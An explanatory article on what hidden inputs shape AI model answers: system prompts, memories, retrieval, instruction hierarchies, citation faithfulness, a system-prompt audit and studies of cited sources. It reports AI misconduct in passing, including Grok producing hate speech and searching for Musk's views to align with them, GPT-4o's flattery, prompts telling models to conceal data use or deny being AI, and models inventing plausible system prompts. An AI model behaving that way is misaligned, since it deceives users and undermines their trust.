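# Hidden influence on AI answers: what users can see, and whether citations and explanations help

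## What stands between a user's question and the answer?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. An exchange with an assistant usually involves more than two parties, though it looks like a conversation between the user and the assistant. Before the model starts its reply, the software around it places the user's question in a much longer text, most of which the user doesn't see. This whole text is called the context.

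The provider is the company that makes the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The operator builds a product on the model, such as a shop's help desk or a recipe app. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A hidden influence is anything the user isn't shown and without which the answer would probably differ. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, since plenty of hidden text is there to make answers better.

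### From question to answer

Suppose somebody asks an assistant, "Which vacuum cleaner should I buy?"

Before the user's question arrives, the model already has a system prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language from the provider or the operator. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes these instructions as guidelines that last through the whole conversation and take precedence over what the user types. They may set a persona, rule out certain topics or list the tools the model can use. Users normally see none of this on screen, and they may not be aware that such messages exist, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI can also insert a system message above the operator's own instructions without the operator learning what is in it.

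The next influence is stored memories about the user, such as "has a dog" or "lives in a small flat". *A Diary It Rereads Every Time* (Bryson, 2026) explains that a language model has no memory in the usual sense. The software around it stores text, searches or summarises it, and sends it to the model again with each request. The user supplied the facts, but the software selects which ones to send. A settings page may list the memories, but the answer need not mention which ones affected it. When OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in October 2026, it added several pages on using such material. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the advice as adjusting to the user's history, not overgeneralising from it, and working it in silently or naturally where possible. This makes answers smoother, but a buyer may get no hint that having a dog affected the recommendation.

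Users can also forget their own instructions while the AI still follows them. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes asking an AI research tool for peer-reviewed work only, forgetting the instruction, and missing useful preprints for months. No error message appeared, because the only sign of such a filter is what is missing from the results. Users may also not know which parts of a long conversation are left after ChatGPT cuts the history to fit what the model can process.

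The model then turns the question into search queries. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night and the model generates the query "76ers scores last night", which loses nothing. The vacuum question gives the model more choice over the wording. With the dog and the flat in the context, the query might become "best vacuum pet hair small apartment", and each added word rules out machines before anyone has compared them. The model writes the queries, but the operator decides whether it has a search tool. Some products display the queries, and others show only that a search is under way.

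A search service ranks pages, and the software copies passages from some of them into the context for the model to draw on, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives outsiders some control over what the model reads. The search company determines the ranking, and each page's publisher, who may be an independent tester or a seller on commission, determines its wording. The user may see a list of links, but a link to a long page doesn't show which passage went to the model.

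Many models also generate a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the final answer. OpenAI withholds this text from users and operators, though it may show a summary, partly because the text may contain material that violates the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons. Reasoning and searching can alternate. The software adds each search result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the model generates a signal that its turn is over. One question about vacuum cleaners can therefore set off several rounds of reading that the buyer never sees.

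The model then generates the answer token by token. For each token, it computes probabilities over the possible continuations, and the software typically draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question in the same context may therefore produce one brand today and another tomorrow. In some designs the model generates source markers as it writes, while in others separate software matches finished sentences to pages, but the resulting citations look alike on the screen.

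### Whose instruction wins

Because many parties write into one context, their instructions will conflict. Providers train their models to rank them, and OpenAI calls its ranking a chain of command. Root rules rank highest; only OpenAI writes them, and no message can override them. System instructions rank second; OpenAI writes these too, and they can vary with the product or the user's age. The operator's instructions rank third (OpenAI calls the operator the "developer"), and the user's rank fourth. Guidelines rank below the user's instructions and are defaults that even a hint from the context can override. Web pages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority.

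In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to act as an agent for a store named Acme, not to bring up other stores, and to steer any question about them back to Acme's products. If a user asks for a competitor's product, OpenAI says the model should decline and offer to describe Acme's similar products. A shopper who asks the same assistant for the best vacuum cleaner will presumably be told about the best one Acme sells. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal, but it lets a shop use them to promote its own products.

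OpenAI defends the wide latitude it gives operators by arguing that those who restrict their users too heavily should lose out to competitors. This seems reasonable for restrictions that users notice, such as a recipe app refusing a question about sport. The argument is weaker for hidden instructions, because users can hardly leave over an instruction they cannot read. OpenAI sets a stricter standard for its own consumer products, committing to further transparency when system messages change behaviour in significant ways. It encourages operators to do the same but does not require it.

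Text in the bottom rank has no authority by default, but it can influence the answer. Suppose a retrieved page contains a sentence telling language models to include a certain link in their reply. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should treat that sentence as information about the page and leave the link out. (A user can delegate authority, for instance by asking the assistant to follow the steps in a particular guide.) But authority concerns only commands, so a very positive review that contains none can still determine which vacuum cleaner the answer recommends. Text with no authority may therefore affect the answer more than anything else in the context.

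Anthropic sets a similar order of authority. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators and users. The chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic the highest authority. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification. They also want Claude to say when it is helping only in part, though it need not say why. A user could therefore learn that an answer is incomplete without learning the reason.

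All of this describes what the companies intend. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and it says the same of the October 2026 revision, in which Mowshowitz found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues more generally that controlling the text of an instruction does not guarantee the behaviour it asks for, because training and the rest of the conversation also affect what the model does. The paper also describes a "prompt stack" written by several parties who cannot fully see one another's constraints. So even an employee of the shop may be unable to say everything that went into its AI assistant's answer.

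### Training leaves no text to show

Suppose the user could read the entire context, every hidden line of it. Something would still be missing.

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training. The initial stage of training adjusts them until the model predicts a large body of text well. If much of that text praises one brand of vacuum cleaner, the model may favour the brand even with the search tool switched off, and nothing in the context will show why. Later stages adjust the parameters to make the model behave more as the provider wants. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own responses during training, using written principles. Askell and Carlsmith write that the content of Claude's constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Because it does so through training,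 the document need not be in the context when a user asks about vacuum cleaners.

Publishing the principles helps up to a point. Anthropic has released its constitution in full, but it may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training and not publish them broadly. Askell and Carlsmith's current understanding is that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that doesn't help the person, might develop a general habit of protecting itself from blame. A user who noticed excessive caution in a product recommendation would be unlikely to trace it to a rule about emotional support.

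Users can also make the reverse mistake of attributing a behaviour to the model's inherent character when a particular system prompt caused it, as Neumann and colleagues point out. The two causes are very hard to tell apart from the outside.

### When does an item count as an influence?

It is tempting to call everything in the context an influence. A better test is counterfactual: remove the item, keep all else fixed, and ask whether the probability of the answer changes. In symbols, if C is the context, i an item in it and A the outcome of interest, then

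influence of i on A = P(A given C) − P(A given C without i).

Nearly any deletion will change the exact wording of a reply, so "the answer" usually means a specific feature that matters, such as which machine the assistant recommends. Suppose it recommends the Alder, a fictional machine, and cites two pages in support. The figures below are also fictional.

| What the test deletes | Probability of recommending the Alder | Does the answer cite it? |
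|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | |
| Operator's line: "Prefer brands we can repair" | 25% | No |
| Memory: "has a dog" | 55% | No |
| A consumer magazine's review | 40% | Yes |
| The manufacturer's page | 70% | Yes |
| A line giving today's date | 70% | No |

The operator's line has the largest influence, 45 percentage points, but the answer never mentions it. The answer cites the manufacturer's page, yet deleting that page from the context doesn't change the recommendation. A reader who relied on the links would credit the manufacturer's page and miss the repair policy.

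The test can miss an item's influence when it checks items one at a time. Suppose two blogs carry the same favourable test result. Deleting either one leaves the probability at 70%, because the other still supplies the result, but deleting both lowers it to 30%. For related reasons, adding up the influences of separate items may not give a meaningful total.

"Keep all else fixed" can also mean more than one thing. The 55% for the dog assumes that the retrieved pages stay the same. But the memory of the dog added "pet hair" to the search query, and without those words the search would have returned other pages. If everything from the query onwards were rerun without the memory, the probability might fall to 20%. The drop to 55% measures the memory's direct effect on the final text, and the drop to 20% measures its total effect. A user who wonders what difference the memory made probably means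 the total effect.

In principle, the definition covers training, because the model could be compared with one trained without the document in question. In practice, that could mean training another model, though researchers have developed approximations that need less computation. Ordinary users are even less able to make the comparison, because they see only one answer sampled from the model's probabilities and can't delete an item they don't know about.

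### Presence, effect and truth

Someone who asks "where did this answer come from?" may want to know what was in the context, what made a difference to the answer, or whether the Alder is in fact a good vacuum cleaner. A complete log would settle what was in the context. The record of where an answer's content came from is called its provenance. Finding out what made a difference takes an experiment like the one in the table, and finding out whether the Alder is good takes evidence about vacuum cleaners.

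None of them settles the others. The operator's repair policy may have influenced the recommendation even though the machine really is the best one for a small flat with a dog. An answer that nobody steered can still be wrong because every page the search returned repeats the same faulty test. A buyer who finds a hidden influence has a reason to check the recommendation, and the strength of that reason depends on whose interest the influence serves.

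Citations blur the distinction because a single link seems to confirm several things at once. Citation correctness means that the source supports the claim, while citation faithfulness means that the model used the source to produce the claim. If the answer gives the Alder's weight and links to a page that states the same weight, the citation is correct. It is still unfaithful if the model took the figure from its training and added the link afterwards. Attaching a fitting source or reason to a claim already written is called post-rationalisation. Even a correct and faithful citation can link to a page that gives the wrong weight. If the buyer instead asks the assistant why it chose the Alder, the reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account in words. That account is also generated text, and whether it matches the actual causes of the choice is again a question about effect.

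Finally, the buyer has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. From a notice reading "this shop prefers brands it can repair", the buyer would learn something true about what influenced the answer. But if the notice put them off a vacuum cleaner that would have suited them, they would end up with the wrong one despite being better informed about the answer.

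## What do hidden instructions say, and can users find out?

Much of a typical system prompt covers routine matters, such as the date, the tools the model can use and the format of its replies. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics: the assistant's role, its capabilities, its style, safety and legal compliance, technical operation, values, and the quality of answers. All seven appear in both the long prompts for general assistants and the shorter ones for single-purpose bots, such as a German teacher for beginners. Because 1,107 of the prompts came from single-purpose bots, the collection shows the range of topics better than it shows the instructions of any widely used assistant.

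Some instructions are oddly specific. In April 2026 the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted a line from OpenAI's instructions for Codex, its coding assistant: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless the user's query clearly calls for it. According to RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where Neumann works, OpenAI added the rule after users noticed that Codex kept bringing up goblins. The rule is harmless, and system prompts are commonly used this way, to correct a habit that the model picked up in training.

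### An audit of 88 products

It is harder to establish whether the instructions serve the user. In *AISPA* (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance), Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They marked each relevant passage, usually a single sentence, as protective of users (+1) or problematic (−1) on one or more of eight dimensions. The examples below come from real products, and some are paraphrased.

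| Dimension | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Never imply having a human body or human experience | "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." |
| Truthfulness | "NEVER lie or make things up." | Skip a trigger that makes no sense and "DO NOT tell the user about it" |
| Privacy | Tell users when others will see their shared data | "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation" |
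| Safety of actions | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command produces no output, assume that it worked |
| User agency | Do what the user asked and nothing more | "I cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking." |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above user requests | Enforce no additional content policies |
| Harm prevention | Respond to emotional distress before anything else | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
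| Fairness and neutrality | Stay polite and neutral | Say anything, even if it is offensive or unkind |

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed passages and marks, six trained annotators then accepted, rejected or added to them, and three experts reviewed what remained. A mark of "problematic" was kept only if all three experts agreed, so the count of problematic instructions is probably low.

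Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (24%) had one on every dimension. Thirty-four products (39%) had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. Such instructions were rare within any one prompt and usually appeared among many protective ones. Only 74 of the 2,420 marks (about 3%) were problematic. Lin and colleagues give a total of 3,249 instructions in their abstract but base their results on the 2,420 marks, which are spread over 1,818 passages. They don't explain the difference.

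The 39% covers different kinds of faults. User agency faults were the most common (18% of products), followed by truthfulness faults (15%). But many of the user agency cases are coding tools and autonomous agents whose prompts instruct them to carry out planned steps without asking for confirmation. This can have serious consequences, but it has little to do with slanting an answer.

The privacy example in the table is much closer to a hidden influence. The same prompt also forbids the model to reveal that it is using the person's data. A user would get an answer fitted to their circumstances, with no way of knowing which ones had affected it. OpenAI's October 2026 advice to work memories in silently or naturally, as Mowshowitz summarised it, is close to the first half of that instruction, though his summary includes no ban on admitting that memories were used.

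The experts classed another 29 passages, from 15 products, as a grey area. Some tell the model to mimic a human or to dodge the question of what it is. Others seem designed to keep people talking, including one that forbids the model to suggest ending the conversation. A third group lets users switch off default behaviour, and a fourth relaxes content rules, in some cases with political wording such as an instruction to avoid "woke" answers. People could reasonably defend several of these, since a companion app that said it was artificial in every message would be tiresome, and letting users override defaults gives them some control.

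Lin and colleagues also rank companies. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective marks and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Venice, whose prompts promise few restrictions, averaged 2.0 protective marks and 3.0 problematic ones. This ranking is easy to overinterpret.

The ranking counts lines, so a long prompt can have more lines marked as protective than a short one without protecting anyone better. Claude also reviewed the prompts first, including those for its own maker's products. Human reviewers checked its proposals, but a first review by another company's model would have been a useful comparison.

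Average prompt length grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 by the end of 2025, and the average number of protective marks rose from 15.0 to 38.4. The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in the first quarter of 2025, fell to 19% by the third, and rose to 29% in the fourth. Because the 88 products are split over several periods, a few prompts can change these percentages considerably.

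### Where the prompts came from

Lin and colleagues took all 88 prompts from six public collections on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The collections include both leaked prompts and prompts that companies disclosed. Relying on these collections probably skews the sample towards products that are popular, have technically minded users or have poorly guarded prompts. The prompts may also be out of date, because a company can replace a prompt the day after it leaks.

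The prompts may also not be authentic. Lin and colleagues searched for each one in the other five collections and found a version for the same product in 50 cases. In 22 of those, more than 70% of the text overlapped, and in 8 the versions were nearly identical. Low overlap doesn't prove forgery, since the versions may date from different months or include different material. But 38 of the prompts have no second copy to compare, and agreement between collections is weaker evidence of authenticity if one copied from another.

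For the vacuum cleaner buyer, the audit's biggest gap is that its sample included no shop's sales assistant. It covered 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants, 9 autonomous agents, 5 search and research tools and 12 specialised applications. The audit also left out "core logic", meaning instructions the product needs to do its job, and a shop might well argue that "recommend our own products" is core logic. The 39% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often commercial assistants favour their operator's goods.

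### Grok in July 2025

A system prompt is ordinary text, so a company can edit it in minutes without retraining the model. The clearest dated case is Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok adopted racist personas and produced hate speech. xAI keeps some of Grok's prompts in a public repository that records every edit, and Neumann and colleagues used it to follow the changes to one prompt over a week.

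On 9 July xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a softer version that permitted such claims. On 15 July it removed a passage about dry humour and being "okay with vulgarity". It also added a rule that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

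A statement from xAI, reproduced by Willison, helps explain the last edit. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", its reasoning was that as an AI it had no opinion, but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it had "tweaked the prompts" to reduce both problems.

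The edit history shows when the wording changed but not how the answers changed, so it can't show how much each edit achieved. Reading a prompt also may not reveal every influence on the answers. xAI attributed the searches for Musk's opinions to the model's reasoning about who had made it, and mentioned no instruction to look them up, so someone who read the entire public prompt on 14 July could have missed this influence.

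An earlier episode concerned an instruction that would have been visible in the prompt's text. Katz's *The Hidden Impact of System Prompts in AI Interactions* discusses a suggestion that the prompt for Grok 3's "thinking" mode included a rule against naming certain public figures as the biggest spreaders of misinformation. An answer written under such a rule can look complete because the reader has no list to compare it with.

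Other companies have used prompts to make quick changes. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt when that older model became too flattering. Anthropic's prompts for Claude at first allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, but within months they prohibited graphic versions of it.

### What companies publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat products in an archive that starts in July 2024. It seems to update the archive quickly. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compared the two models' prompts two days after Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026. Willison calls Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. This seems to conflict with the existence of xAI's repository, unless Willison doesn't count xAI as a major lab or the repository as full publication.

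"Publishing the prompt" can also refer to different texts. Lin and colleagues worked from a text of about 102,000 characters for Claude Opus 4.6, while another collection had 237,000 characters for the same model because it included full descriptions of the tools. A company could publish its core instructions word for word and still omit more than half of the text that precedes a user's question. An archive of Anthropic's own chat prompts also doesn't include the instructions a shop wrote for an assistant it built on Claude.

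OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec* but generally not ChatGPT's system prompts. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide from UCSF, lists security and misuse concerns among the reasons. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT or its other consumer products. Breaking this commitment would embarrass the company, but users can't check whether it is kept without seeing the messages. OpenAI adds that the *Model Spec* describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and other layers.

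In the same document, OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and argues that this keeps any shift "transparent and legible". That is true for users who give the instruction themselves. But operators, such as companies that build products on OpenAI's models, can also override these defaults within OpenAI's higher rules, and users may never see an operator's instruction, even if it is explicit.

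Announcements of changes are patchy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include an entry from 22 January 2026 titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". It says that GPT-5.2 Instant will be more conversational and adapt its tone better, but doesn't give the old or new wording. An entry dated 4 February covers how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI had shortened two of the settings on 10 January because users preferred faster responses, and had unintentionally shortened a third, which it was now restoring. Users could not have learned about these changes from the system prompt, even if they had read all of it.

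### Asking the assistant

Users can ask a model for its hidden instructions, but most providers keep their prompts confidential and many models are instructed to refuse such requests, as Neumann and colleagues note in *Prompt Governance?*. Some providers recommend that operators do the same. The paper cites Microsoft training material in which the model is to "respectfully decline" because its rules are "confidential and permanent".

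OpenAI wants its models to be explicit when they can't fulfil an instruction, but this requirement is subject to a section called "Do not reveal privileged information". In September 2025 OpenAI clarified its wording on keeping system and operator messages confidential, and in August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Under these rules, or Anthropic's rules on partial help, a user has a fair chance of learning that some limit exists.

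A duty to be open about refusals doesn't obviously cover hidden preferences. If the shop's assistant ranks repairable brands first, it hasn't refused anything. To find out, the buyer would have to ask directly whether the shop prefers certain brands, and then decide how much to trust the reply.

Suppose the buyer thinks it equally likely that there is or isn't a hidden preference. Suppose also that an assistant with one gives no sign of it 85% of the time, while an assistant without one correctly reports none 95% of the time and invents one in the remaining 5%. (These figures are made up.) After a reply that mentions no preference, the probability that one exists is

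0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95) ≈ 0.47.

A denial lowers the buyer's estimated probability of a hidden instruction from 50% to 47%. An admission would raise it to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%, which still leaves a one-in-four chance that the model made the instruction up.

Maintainers of the GitHub prompt collections told Lin and colleagues that they compare results from separate sessions and check that the text fits the product, because a model can make up a convincing system prompt. An ordinary user with a single reply has done neither. Even an accurate reply may be incomplete, quoting the operator's instructions but leaving out the provider's.

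If a user does obtain the genuine text, it would help an analyst decide what to test, as Orange's *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model’s Responses* points out, but studies disagree on whether models obey their prompts. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers for *Prompt Governance?*. Some of those papers report that explicit statements of values reduce unsafe outputs, while others report that models remain unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety instructions. Several studies suggest that models follow values instilled in training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user specifies. A line in a prompt is therefore good evidence of what its writer wanted but weaker evidence of what the model did.

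### What users say they want

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users of AI systems about system prompts. Of these users, 43% knew that system prompts exist, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and 12% had been unaware of them. When asked whether they wanted transparency about system prompts, 68% said definitely and 21% said it depended on the situation. The widely quoted figure of 89% combines these two groups. Those who said it depended often mentioned sensitive tasks, such as medical, legal or financial advice, and cases where the assistant had refused an innocent request.

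They disagreed about what form disclosure should take. The complete prompt was the most popular option (27%), followed by a summary (23%). People leaned towards the full text in a settings page and towards a summary when starting a new chat. The most popular times for disclosure were first use (60%), system updates (55%) and visits to the settings (55%).

About 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid argument against making prompts public, and 57% accepted the potential for misuse, but most still wanted transparency. Participants were least comfortable with instructions that give the AI a role or persona, and most comfortable with those on safety and compliance.

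79% of participants wanted some influence over system prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely. More people chose to set preferences (20%), pick from ready-made options (15%) or have the prompt adapt automatically (14%). Several doubted they could predict what an edit would do, and some worried that full control would let people remove safeguards.

These figures come from a small, English-speaking and fairly expert group. Participants rated their AI knowledge at 62 out of 100 on average, and 44% used AI at least daily. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 89%, and this wasn't a random sample of the world's users. Lin and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as "nearly 90% of users" demanding greater transparency.

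The survey also measured only what participants said they wanted. By the time they reached the transparency questions, they had spent several stages weighing the risks and benefits of system prompts, and they gave up nothing by saying yes. Someone who ticks "complete prompt" may not read 30,000 characters of instructions before buying a product.

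## What outside material shaped an answer, and how much of it is shown?

Even if a company published its entire system prompt, users would not know which web pages shaped a particular answer, because the software fetches new pages for each question. The links under the answer identify some of these pages. Identifying the rest requires recording the search as it happens.

While ChatGPT produces an answer, OpenAI's server sends the user's browser a stream of small messages. Some carry the text that appears on screen. Others carry the search queries, the pages the search returned and the pages the model selected as references. The user sees only some of this material. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues saved the streams from their own accounts between March and July 2026 and counted what was in them.

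They used 80 questions from a public collection of real exchanges with AI search tools, half in Chinese and half in English. They put each question 20 times to each of two models built to answer quickly, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. They also tested GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons at greater length before answering. OpenAI retired both before data collection was complete, so their figures come from only about 30 questions each.

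### From pages retrieved to pages cited

| Version | Search queries per answer | Main candidate pages | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

For an average answer, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main candidates and cited 6.5 pages, leaving at least 17 candidates uncited. GPT-5.4 Thinking left at least 65 uncited, or 89% of its candidates. The version that did the most searching cited the smallest share of what it found, though it answered a different set of questions.

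Users probably see even fewer than 6.5 links. Some search results come with supporting pages, and Jiang and colleagues count those pages as cited whenever the model selects the main result, even if the screen doesn't show them separately.

GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched for something other than the user's exact words in every run where the stream included the queries. The queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 GPT-5.3 runs. Many rewrites are presumably as harmless as the one about the 76ers' score. But when the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.5 searched only in English in about 70% of runs. Someone who asks in Chinese for a good vacuum cleaner may get a recommendation based mainly on English-language reviews, perhaps of machines that local shops don't sell.

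GPT-5.4 Thinking usually searched in several rounds, and its later queries were narrower. It limited about a quarter of its first-round queries to a particular website, compared with 55% of later ones. An early page could therefore influence the rest of the search without appearing among the links.

Asking again doesn't bring back the same evidence. Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs as

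overlap = pages found in both runs ÷ different pages found in either run.

For GPT-5.5, the average overlap between the pages found in two runs of the same question was 0.29. Two runs that each found 20 pages, with 9 in common, would have an overlap of 9/31, or about 0.29. Over 20 runs of one question, GPT-5.5 found 132 different pages on average. About 45% of these appeared in only one run, and 8% appeared in at least 14. Websites were somewhat more stable than individual pages, with an overlap of 0.40.

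A user also cannot reconstruct the list by searching elsewhere. Five pages of Google results contained, on average, 6% of the pages that GPT-5.5 cited in any of its 20 runs. Adding everything that comparable models found through OpenAI's service for developers raised this to 26%. ChatGPT can also change models without notice. In two sessions it switched to a fallback model, after 14 runs in one and 16 in the other.

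These observations cover one product over four months, and 80 questions can't represent everything people ask it. A bigger sample probably wouldn't remove the gap between retrieved and cited pages, because the gap is so large, but the exact averages may already be out of date.

### Why an uncited page may still have mattered

An uncited page may have had no effect on the answer. The streams record which pages the search returned, but the counterfactual test would require rerunning answers with single pages removed, which Jiang and colleagues did not do.

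Still, such a page can affect the answer in ordinary ways. If one page reports that the Alder's main rival loses suction after a year, the model may leave the rival out, and the answer then has no sentence about the rival where a link could go. Two pages may report the same test result, and the model may link to only one of them. A page might also supply a brand name for the next search query, which might then find the pages that the answer does cite.

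It is only partly clear what distinguishes cited pages from uncited ones. Cited pages tended to appear in more of the other runs. When one cited and one uncited page are picked at random from the same GPT-5.5 run, the cited page is the more frequent one in other runs about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cited pages also tended to have longer excerpts in the search results, with 17% of excerpts running to at least 500 characters, compared with 2% for uncited pages. Jiang and colleagues warn that excerpt length may be a proxy for something else, such as the type of website.

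Citation counts are also a poor guide to how much each source contributed. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity, an AI search engine, on about 600 prompts. It scored each cited page on how often, how early and in how many paragraphs the answer referred to it, and on how closely the answer's wording matched the page's.

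Perplexity cited 16.4 pages per prompt, Google 12.1 and ChatGPT 6.9. The average score for how closely a cited page resembled the answer was 0.06 for Perplexity and Google, and 0.27 for ChatGPT. Part of the gap may arise because each page can cover more of an answer when fewer are cited. Resemblance also isn't the same as influence. The score would miss a page that led the model to leave a product out, and it could be high for a page that repeats what the model had already learned in training.

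Some answers have no links. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a test by Aiso Boost, a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers. The company asked a GPT model 16 questions, ten times each, with web search available. Four of the questions never produced a citation, yet answers without citations still named established brands. The names may have come from the model's training or from a page that the system used without citing it, and the data can't show which.

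### Who publishes the cited pages?

A visible link is of limited use to someone who doesn't know who publishes the page. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) checked the sources behind Evrópuvefur, an independent, government-funded service at the University of Iceland that answers the public's questions about the European Union. They did this in the months before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the EU, when the service was preparing to relaunch with Google's Gemini models.

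The system answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's own archive of expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed as many of the answers as they could. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, or 35%. Their 110 flags on web sources fell on about 10% of the pages cited. Of those flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The most common complaints in the students' comments were that a source was partisan or an opinion piece.

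Readers could hardly have told from the writing which web answers had a flagged source. Those answers addressed the question 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the others, and neither this difference nor the differences in language quality and invented content were statistically significant. Readers also couldn't have learned from any single answer that the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in all 287 web answers.

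Einarsson and colleagues also tested how far the system prompt controlled the sources. The prompt included a list of trusted websites for the model to prefer. Without the list, 12% of citations went to websites on it; with the list, 21% did. A citizen who had obtained the prompt and assumed that the model followed it would have been wrong about nearly four citations in five. (A website missing from the list isn't necessarily a bad source.)

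The archive avoided the trust problem because editors had approved every article, but its articles dated from 2011 to 2013. Answers based on it addressed the question in 48.5% of reviews, compared with 91.5% for web search. When the archive had too little material, the answer usually disclosed this. To offer both reliable sources and wide coverage, a service would need someone to keep such an archive up to date.

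The pages an AI answer cites may themselves be AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the cited pages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but wrongly flagging 2% of human-written pages would account for less than two of those 16 percentage points. AI-written pages can be accurate, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge, but two links may look like independent confirmation when both pages are AI rewordings of the same original.

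### Local news that isn't

In September 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in Politico of how often chatbots cited partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, including through a browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it stands to gain if people worry about chatbots' sources.

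ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). That is too few answers for a firm ranking. NewsGuard's prompts involved 12 chosen sites, six on the left and six on the right, so the 48.2% probably overstates how often chatbots cite such sites on election questions in general. The choice of prompts is less likely to explain why the chatbots almost never gave warnings.

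For two of the publications, the name on a link isn't enough to show who owns them. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. According to Novaknown, readers learned this only through reporting by an actual local newspaper, the Juneau Independent. That newspaper also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

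In other cases, even journalists can't find out who owns a cited site. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, investigated such sites for the US broadcaster NPR and found that ChatGPT's responses drew on them, while Google's products avoided promoting them. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. A voter who browsed the site might have noticed that, but would still not have learned who was paying for it.

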